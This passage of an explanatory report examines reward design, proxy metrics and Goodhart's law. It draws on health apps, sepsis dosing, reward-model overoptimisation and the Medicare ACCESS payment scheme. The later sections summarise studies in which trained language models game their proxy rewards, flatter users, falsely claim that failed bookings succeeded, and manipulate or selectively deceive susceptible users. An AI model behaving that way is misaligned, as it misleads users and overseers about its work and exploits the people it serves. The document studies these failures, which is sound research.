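Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also becomes less reliable if the app succeeds. In the first few months, most participants don't yet choose low-sodium food out of habit, so opening the app is a reasonable sign that they are thinking about it. By the last month, someone who has learned what to order may make good choices without the app. The algorithm gets a reward of 0 for her, just as it does for someone who has lost interest, and may learn to notify both of them less. The team accepted this because too many notifications are tiresome anyway. Fewer notifications seem fine for the person who has learned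 what to order, but the person who has lost interest may need help most.

The trial's design offers a way to check the reward. At first, everyone in the notification group gets a notification on 80% of visits. After two months, the researchers randomly move half of that group to the version that learns from openings. If those people then eat less salt than the other half, openings were a useful reward. Each half contains only about a quarter of all participants, though, so the comparison may be imprecise. For future trials, Gonzalez and colleagues suggest adding a cost for messages, as Oralytics does, or rewarding an intermediate result closer to what people eat.

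Oralytics also depended on participants opening its app, because the app could collect new decisions from the server only then. Staff therefore texted people who hadn't opened it for five days, but the team kept app openings out of the reward.

### Rewarding only the final outcome

Designers could avoid short-term proxies by rewarding only the final outcome. For toothbrushing, the system might make thousands of decisions before a single dental examination, which would not show which prompts had helped. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

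Intensive care is more promising because the final outcome is known within weeks. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned dosing from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients. It divides up to 72 hours of care into four-hour steps. At each step it assigns the patient to one of 750 groups based on their condition and recommends one of 25 combinations of doses. The reward is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if they don't, with no reward at intermediate steps.

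The algorithm assigns credit by working backwards. It values the last group a patient was in by how often patients in that group survived, then values each earlier group by the values of the groups it tended to lead to. The reasoning is the same as for $V(s)$ above, with survival in place of brushing quality.

Survival is clearly a suitable goal, but it is a very sparse signal because each patient provides only one result for as many as 18 decisions. The 750 groups and 25 dose combinations make 18,750 pairs to evaluate, many of which doctors rarely or never tried.

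The records are also confounded. Doctors give more vasopressors to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. If doctors responded to signs of deterioration that are missing from the database, high doses will look more dangerous than they are. Oralytics avoids this because its algorithm randomises the prompts, but randomising vasopressor doses would be much harder to justify.

The same problem affects evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give roughly the doses the AI Clinician would have chosen. That could mean its doses are better, or that doctors and the algorithm tend to agree about patients who are easier to treat. Researchers can estimate how well the system would do by giving extra weight to patients whose treatment matched its advice, but very few patients receive matching treatment throughout. If doctors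 agreed with the system half the time at each of 18 steps, only about one patient in 262,000 would receive matching treatment at every step, and the study's main test set had about 79,000 patients. Omer Gottesman and colleagues have warned that such estimates can depend on a handful of patients, even when the dataset is enormous.

Later researchers have stopped rewarding survival alone. In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues defined four scenarios in which some decisions would be clearly hazardous. In three of the scenarios, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made. The researchers then changed the reward to meet their safety requirements and retrained the system, which made it safer without reducing its estimated performance. The new reward drew on doctors' knowledge of what is dangerous, so the algorithm got feedback during treatment instead of only at the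 end, when survival was known.

In a 2025 study in *JAMA*, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues addressed a narrower question, using reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin for patients already on another vasopressor. Their rule would have started it in 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment was consistent with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). One decision about when to start a drug is much easier to evaluate than 18 decisions about doses, and a randomised trial could test the rule directly. But the comparison relies on records, so unrecorded differences between patients could account for some or all of the benefit.

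### Combining several aims

Most systems have more than one aim, and the reward has to combine them. Suppose the walking app's developers are choosing between four notification plans for a user, and want to increase exercise without sending too many notifications. A weighted sum might subtract three minutes of exercise for each notification.

| Plan | Exercise (minutes a week) | Notifications a week | Weighted sum |
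|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 4 | 140 − 12 = 128 |
| B | 180 | 10 | 180 − 30 = 150 |
| C | 220 | 20 | 220 − 60 = 160 |
| D | 260 | 28 | 260 − 84 = 176 |

Depending on how the developers combine the two aims, any of the four plans can win:

- The *weighted sum* picks D, since at this price its extra exercise more than pays for 28 notifications.
- A *hard limit* of 21 notifications a week, with as much exercise as possible below it, picks C.
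- *Ranked priorities*, with few notifications first and exercise used only to break ties, pick A.
- *Target ranges* of 150 to 300 minutes of exercise and 5 to 14 notifications pick B, the only plan inside both.

A weighted sum is easy for an algorithm to learn from, because every small improvement changes the score. But someone has to decide how many minutes of exercise a notification is worth, and a small change in that value can switch which plan scores highest. D scores highest below about 4.4 minutes, B between there and about 6.7, and A above that. C never scores highest, though it looks like a sensible compromise, because a mixture of B and D would give slightly more exercise for the same number of notifications. A weighted sum never selects an option that a mixture of others beats in this way. If the app has to use a single plan, however, the mixture isn't available, and a user can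 coherently prefer C even though no weight would select it.

Hard limits suit things that nobody should have to weigh against other goals, such as users' sleep. But they treat all cases on the same side of the limit alike. If the limit is 21 notifications, sending 21 is as acceptable as sending none, and sending 22 is ruled out even if it would double the amount of exercise.

Ranked priorities are stricter still. If limiting notifications comes first, no amount of exercise justifies sending one more. If exercise comes first, the app will send any number of notifications to gain one extra minute. Developers can make the ranking more reasonable by adding a threshold. For example, the app could aim first for 150 minutes of exercise and then for as few notifications as possible. With that rule, it would choose B.

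Target ranges work well when more isn't always better, as with blood sugar in ACCORD. But every result inside the range earns the same reward. If the developers had set a range only for exercise, B, C and D would have tied.

Oralytics combines several of these approaches. The cap on brushing quality works like the upper end of a target range, the 20% and 80% probabilities are hard limits, and subtracting the penalty makes the training reward a weighted sum. For the walking app, before writing any formula, the developers could show some users the four plans and ask which they would want. If most of them chose C, the developers wouldn't need to spend time tuning the penalty for a notification.

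## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect objective

Even a carefully designed reward differs from the intended outcome, so developers also have to decide how hard to optimise the reward. If they optimise it too hard, the outcome stops improving or gets worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

Suppose the walking app's developers score 1,000 notification plans in a short trial and adopt the one with the highest score. Each plan's score is its true benefit plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, because the variances of benefit and error add, so the winner's expected score is $3.24 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 4.6$. Benefit accounts for half the variance in scores, so on average it makes up half of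 any given score. The winner's expected benefit is therefore about 2.3.

More generally, the expected benefit is $\rho^2$ times the score, where $\rho$ is the correlation between benefit and score. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the same split and counts the remaining share, $1-\rho^2$, as waste. The developers will be disappointed if they expected 4.6, but they have still chosen well. Searching a million plans would raise the true benefit to about 3.4.

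This reassuring result depends on the error having thin tails. Suppose the error instead follows a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but produces extreme values far more often. A tracker that occasionally logs a bumpy bus ride as 80,000 steps might have errors like this. The average true benefit then depends very differently on how the developers choose:

| Method of choosing | Normal error | Cauchy error |
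|---|---|---|
| The better of two random plans | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| A random plan from the top 10% | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| The best of 1,000 plans | 2.29 | 0.006 |

With normal errors, a very high score usually combines a fairly large benefit with a fairly large error, because a huge value of either is so rare. With Cauchy errors, a very high score is much more likely to come from a single huge error. The winning plan then typically scores in the hundreds, and its score gives almost no information about its benefit.

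If a measure's error is independent of a plan's true benefit, choosing the highest-scoring plan can waste the developers' effort, but it can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because a more beneficial plan always has at least as good a chance of scoring highest. The choice does harm on average only when the error is related to the benefit, as when frightening messages raise app openings. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law *weak* when overoptimising the measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one applies.

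### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four ways that optimising a proxy can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each has a counterpart in health:

- *Regressional*: the proxy differs from the goal by some error, so the best score overstates the benefit. A clinic that picks its best physiotherapist by last month's recoveries will usually find that the winner does less well this month.
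- *Extremal*: the relationship changes at extreme values. Walking more probably helps Martin, but 30,000 steps a day might ruin his knees.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't improve the goal. The drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats without preventing the deaths that went with them.
- *Adversarial*: somebody games the proxy. An employee who gets an insurance discount for walking could strap the tracker to a dog.

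*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule. Developers can shrink each score towards the average, shrinking less reliable scores more. If the average is 0, a plan that scores 4 on a measure with a reliability of 0.5 has an expected benefit of 2, while a plan that scores 3 with a reliability of 0.9 has an expected benefit of 2.7, so developers should prefer the second. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because data from the normal range may contain no sign of them.

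### When the objective leaves something out

Even a proxy measured without error can be incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a minimum value. The machine maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

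Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to increase one the objective includes, and score higher.

This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Suppose a user cares only about exercise and rest, where $x$ and $y$ are the weekly hours of each above or below what the user needs. An extra hour of one costs an hour of the other, so $x + y \le 0$. Each hour of shortfall doubles the harm:

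$$U = -\left(2^{-x} + 2^{-y}\right).$$

A coach that maximises exercise alone moves the user down this table:

| Exercise, $x$ | Rest, $y$ | Utility, $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The coach helps at first, but by the third row it has undone all of that benefit. If the user refused to give up more than one hour of needed rest, the coach would have to stop at $x = 1$, where utility is −2.5, which is still better than at the start.

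The second theorem gives the general condition, which concerns the set of possible states with utility at least $u$. If this set is closed and bounded for every $u$, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this guarantee fails if the set is not closed and bounded for some $u$.

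The proof extends the trading argument. A closed and bounded set contains a state with the highest proxy score among all states at least as good as $u$. Taking a little more from the omitted attribute gives a higher score, so the states with the highest proxy scores must all be worse than $u$. In the example, any plan with more than five hours of extra exercise has a utility below −32.

The theorem holds however the machine optimises, but it assumes that the machine keeps optimising indefinitely. A phone app has much less power over its users, who can ignore or delete it. The philosopher Sven Neth has also objected that the model considers only proxies that omit an attribute altogether, when a proxy might include every attribute in simplified form.

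One solution is to forbid the machine from changing the omitted attributes. If it leaves them unchanged, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to enforce when the list of attributes is long and unknown. It can also rule out all progress. The user in the example starts with two spare hours of rest, and a coach that could not change them could not add any exercise.

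### What the curves look like in experiments

Much of the experimental work concerns *reward models*, networks that learn from people's comparisons of answers and then score a chatbot's answers during training. Testing these against human judgement at every stage is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model.

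They measured how hard they were optimising by the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the optimised system's behaviour has moved from the original's. If a system generates $N$ answers and picks the best, the standard formula for the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives about 0.19 for the better of two answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. As the divergence grew, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell.

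With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 and returns to its starting point at about 55.

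Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the formula also fitted methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

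Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Rubric Dropout* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions. A weaker AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and every 20 steps a stronger judge also graded the model on 1,000 other health questions, using criteria written by physicians. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, though the stronger judge might make errors of its own as the answers change.

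The proposed remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them with little effort. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score was 28.2% without this change and 30.1% with about half the criteria dropped. The peak score hardly changed (31.5% against 31.2%), so the method mostly slowed the decline.

Performance on the intended outcome can also start to fall almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, the model was writing longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 cases was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

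Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true outcome worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks every answer correctly, so picking the answer with the highest proxy score does no damage. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

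### Setting a limit in advance

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the right amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

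where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. They therefore recommend setting $K$ at roughly $\log(pM)$.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with small reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold model. The highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. By this rule, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A model again stood in for human preferences, and they leave tests with real human preferences to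 future work.

Developers who have human ratings can try to predict the start of the curve of human gain against divergence for their own proxy. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) approximates the gain as $A\sqrt d + Bd$, where $d$ is the divergence itself, not its square root. $A$ depends on how strongly the proxy and the human ratings move together, and $B$ on how that relationship bends among high-scoring items. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of $B$, so correlation alone can't show which will level off first.

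The method predicted gains on new items better than using $A$ alone. But the researchers checked it only up to a divergence of 0.10, which is weaker optimisation than picking the better of two answers. In a test with real training, the gain was only about half the idealised gain. The method could help a team reject a poor proxy early, but it can't predict where a strong optimiser will start doing harm.

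### Recent theory and its conditions

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. It builds on work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which both study the discrepancy between proxy and goal among the options with the highest proxy scores. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, optimisation stays useful, which is the *benign* case. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls to zero and can then turn negative. In the worst case, the goal's value falls without limit.

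These results cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues argue separately that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal mathematically, so nobody can know the discrepancy's tail, and that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out.

For the walking app, this is mainly a reason to keep measuring. The developers can't write a formula for a good life, but blood pressure readings will show fairly soon if they have optimised too hard. The argument is stronger for systems that might resist correction once they pass the breaking point, which is the case Maier and colleagues consider.

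Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective would have to contain. They consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for how good the outcome is, regardless of how it gets there. To perform at or above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, they prove, the proxy must carry at least

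$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\right)$$

bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome if it tried. $\varepsilon$ is close to the value an agent would produce by maximising an objective unrelated to what people want, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities.

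With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p_{\max}$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but perhaps feasible. The paper's example is an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on numbers like these, which the paper illustrates but doesn't estimate.

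The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach.

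A more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. If these policies might differ in how good they really are, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy, optimised at some limited strength, to beat them. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or strength.

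Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a proxy can pass a strict test and still lead to disaster. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives human value to its minimum, whichever optimisation method the agent uses. Their three models have different conditions:

- *A finite world.* The proxy may disagree with human values in at most a share $\beta$ of states. If people value states differently and consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever $\beta$ is large enough to allow one disagreement. In their railway example, the agent agrees with people about three of four switch settings but gives its top score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash.
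- *A continuous, bounded world.* Both value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. The test requires that they rarely differ by more than some tolerance, when the testers sample states from a probability density. A catastrophic proxy can pass however strict the test is.
- *A world of attributes.* The proxy rises with everything people care about but may trade those things off differently. If the possible states are bounded, some such proxy drives human value to a level $\eta$ or below exactly when people give a value that low to some state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

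The third model addresses Neth's objection by including every attribute. A restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction might still serve as many terrible meals as possible, because it gives satisfaction the wrong weight. But it can minimise value only if the set of possible states has an odd shape.

In the continuous model, the proof constructs a proxy by adding a very thin spike to human values at the worst state, so that this state gets the proxy's highest score. Cross and colleagues call this proxy "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist but don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Passing a random test is therefore weak evidence against rare, extreme errors, although training may be unlikely to produce such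 errors.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Someone can see the outcome peak, or can choose a cautious limit beforehand | Repeated measurement, and any gains beyond the stopping point |
| Stay close to a trusted policy | Harm is rare under that policy, and the proxy has no enormous errors on rare actions | Good but unusual actions stay rare |
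| Sample from the good options | Ordinary options are fairly safe | Much of the gain when the proxy is sound |
| Treat the objective as evidence | The system gives enough weight to something close to the intended objective | Less ambition in unfamiliar situations |
| Ask people when unsure | The system notices its uncertainty, and people can judge the answer | People's time and attention |

Stopping early would have worked well in the medical experiment, where the score at step 240 was higher than the later average with or without dropout. But finding that point required a judge that cost about 20 times as much as the one used for training. Measuring actual health could take months. Picking the best of 30 noisy checkpoints also overstates the result, for the same reason that picking the best of 1,000 plans does.

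To keep a system close to a trusted policy, developers usually subtract a penalty from its proxy score, proportional to its KL divergence from that policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, meaning higher proxy scores without real improvement. The penalty restrains overall behaviour but can allow a large change in a rare action. Suppose the trusted policy takes an action once in a million decisions, and the new policy takes it once in a hundred. The action is now 10,000 times as frequent, but this adds only about 0.08 to the divergence. If the proxy hugely overrates the action, the system can raise its score a lot while appearing to stay close to the trusted policy.

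A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, prevents this by ranking the options that a trusted policy might produce and picking at random from the top share $q$. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. With $q = 0.1$, an action that the policy would take once in a million decisions would happen at most once in 100,000. This helps only if ten times the policy's usual expected harm is acceptable.

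Cross and colleagues recommend work on quantilisers, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that they will sacrifice too much performance to be worthwhile. The opening example supports both views. Sampling from the top 10% of options loses nearly half the benefit when errors are normally distributed, but does about 50 times better than taking the top-scoring option when errors follow a Cauchy distribution. Developers who don't know which kind of error they have are choosing between a modest, likely loss and a large, uncertain one. For an app that only schedules notifications, stopping early seems the better choice, because the harm from a bad plan is limited and visible.

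A system could instead treat the written objective as evidence of what its designers meant, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called *inverse reward design* in 2017. Developers who wrote "more steps are better" were probably picturing people who walk between 3,000 and 10,000 steps. Three interpretations fit that range equally well. The benefit might keep growing, level off at 8,000 steps, or turn into harm at very high counts. Suppose 8,000 steps is worth 8 under all three interpretations, while 25,000 steps is worth 25, 8 and −10 respectively. The average at 25,000 is about 7.7, which is less than 8, so the system would recommend 8,000. If the developers had not thought to include the harmful case, the average would be 16.5, and Martin would get a target of 25,000.

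The system could also ask the designer about uncertain outcomes, as Marklund and colleagues suggest, which reduces how much the objective has to specify at the start. In the exercise and rest example, a developer could choose exercise as the target, check regularly, and stop when the user needed rest as much as exercise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updates like this lead to steady improvement if the system moves slowly between checks and never sacrifices one attribute without a gain in another. Without the second condition, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

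Human feedback is limited and can itself become a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares rules for a machine that proposes changes for a fallible person to accept or refuse. Under one rule, the machine proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept, and under another, it proposes whatever should leave them best off, allowing for mistakes they might make. An AI coach following the first rule might keep suggesting a short walk because the user always agrees to it, even if a longer one would do more good.

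## Preventing gains in the score that help no one

A developer can choose a sound measure, optimise it cautiously, and still see it rise without anyone being better off. An AI health coach, or the company that runs it, could raise its score in four ways that don't improve anyone's health:

- *Influencing the answers*: the coach sends a flattering message just before each monthly well-being questionnaire.
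- *Changing what the person wants*: it talks Martin out of walking across England, so he reports that he is meeting all his goals.
- *Choosing whom to serve*: the company advertises to people who have just started blood pressure tablets, whose readings would have fallen anyway.
- *Changing what gets recorded*: the app asks users to repeat a high blood pressure reading but accepts a low one the first time.

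A learning algorithm can discover the first two without anyone intending it. If the reward comes from a person's judgement, one way to increase the reward is to change the person.

### Preferences that the system can change

Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the reward as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, the system's actions can change $\theta$.

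In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and the assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food and feeling content, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

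Some invented monthly ratings show how much depends on which Alice does the judging:

| What the assistant does that month | Rating by worried Alice | Rating by reassured Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages healthy meals | 3 | −4 |
| Says her diet is fine | −6 | 5 |

Alice starts out worried and would stay worried without the assistant. If it tells her that her diet is fine, she is reassured from the next month on and never goes back. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose judgement should count, which give these results over 12 months:

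| Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's, each month as she is then | Reassures her (49 against 36) | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Alice's at the end, applied to the whole year | Reassures her (60 against 36) | Ignores her original objection completely |
| Alice's at the start | Encourages her (36 against −72) | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
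| Alice's as she would have been without the assistant | Encourages her | Gives up on improving her views beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Alice's each month, with no influence on how her views develop | Encourages her | Rules out good influence too |
| Alice's this month, ignoring the future | Encourages her (3 against −6) | Fails when harmful influence is pleasant at once |
| One version of Alice chosen by the designers | Depends on their choice | Someone has to decide which Alice is right |
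| Every version's, each at least as satisfied as with no assistant | Nothing | Often leaves nothing useful to do |

The first rule is close to how many recommendation systems learn, because they add up clicks as they happen. In this example it favours encouragement over periods of up to five months and reassurance over periods of six months or more, which are long enough to make up for the unpleasant first month. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one irreversible change of mind. If the person's long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

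Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent score gains that help no one. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

Judging by Alice's original wishes seems right here, because she asked for help resisting this change. But suppose she had an eating disorder, and "reassured" meant that she had recovered. The same numbers would then describe good treatment, and judging by her original wishes would keep her ill. More generally, Carroll and colleagues say that the mathematical structure may not show which influence is legitimate. Their strictest rule requires every version of the person to be at least as well off as with no assistant, which avoids having to decide which influence is legitimate, but in Alice's case even a mixture of encouragement and reassurance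 fails that test.

They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of it. An AI health coach could at least keep a record of what Alice asked for and what it has said to her since. If she later drops her goal, that decision should get less weight if it followed months of soothing messages from the coach than if it followed a talk with her doctor.

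### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to influence the people who rate them. They took a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy-style talk, travel booking, advice on risky decisions and political questions.

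When all simulated users gave ratings the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in every setting. For example, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad news low ratings.

The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward the model for endorsing harmful choices. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved badly only with them. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

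Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (unjustified agreement or praise) showed no difference between this model and the original. Small spot checks could also miss the problem, since a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

The attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from travelling.

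The experiment used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. It shows that this kind of targeting can emerge from ordinary training, but gives little evidence of how often it happens in products. Similarly, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou found that training models to sell more to simulated customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In a milder case with real users, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

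An AI coach that writes its own messages and learns from users' ratings has many ways to raise those ratings without helping users. A system like Oralytics has far fewer, because its algorithm chooses only whether to send a prompt and people approve the wording.

### Paying for results

Companies face similar temptations when customers pay them by results. The largest current example in health technology is ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year test in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The test began on July 5, 2026, and pays organisations to manage chronic conditions with tools such as apps, connected devices and AI-assisted coaching.

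The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, normally pays for each activity. Its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* argues that paying this way is a poor fit for continuous, remote care and could become very expensive, because software can deliver extra activities at little cost. ACCESS instead pays a fixed amount per patient and largely lets the organisation providing care choose the treatment.

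CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment for someone with high blood pressure at $360 in the first year and $180 in a follow-on year. First-year amounts for other conditions range from $180 for chronic pain, depression or anxiety to $420 for diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes the rest, unless the organisation waives it. CMS withholds half of Medicare's share until the patient's 12 months are over.

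A patient with high blood pressure must get their systolic pressure (the higher number) below 130 mmHg or reduce it by at least 15 mmHg. There is also a weight target, and patients with high cholesterol or prediabetes have targets for those conditions. A patient counts as a success only if they meet every target that applies to them.

Until the end of 2027, an organisation earns full payment if at least 50% of its patients succeed. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a threshold that rises with each year of participation. Below the threshold, payment falls in proportion, down to a minimum of half. (A separate deduction applies if too many patients start duplicate treatment elsewhere.)

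For 1,000 new patients with high blood pressure, Medicare's share of the full payment is $288,000. If 400 succeed, the organisation gets 40/50 of that, or $230,400. Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional one adds $576 to the payment, and successes beyond 500 add nothing. The organisation can therefore afford to take some patients who will probably miss their targets, but once it reaches 500 it has no direct financial reason to help the others reach theirs.

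American Action Forum's *Medicare’s ACCESS Model Goes Live* reports that more than 180 organisations joined the model's first group. They include start-ups built around AI. Digital health companies disagree about the payment rates, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*. In September, CMS announced four more programmes for spring 2027, covering heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco (Vaidya, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, 2026). By late November, Medicare patients were receiving letters about the scheme (NCPA, *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS*, 2026). The first patients won't complete their 12 months until July 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the scheme improves their health.

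### Selecting easy patients

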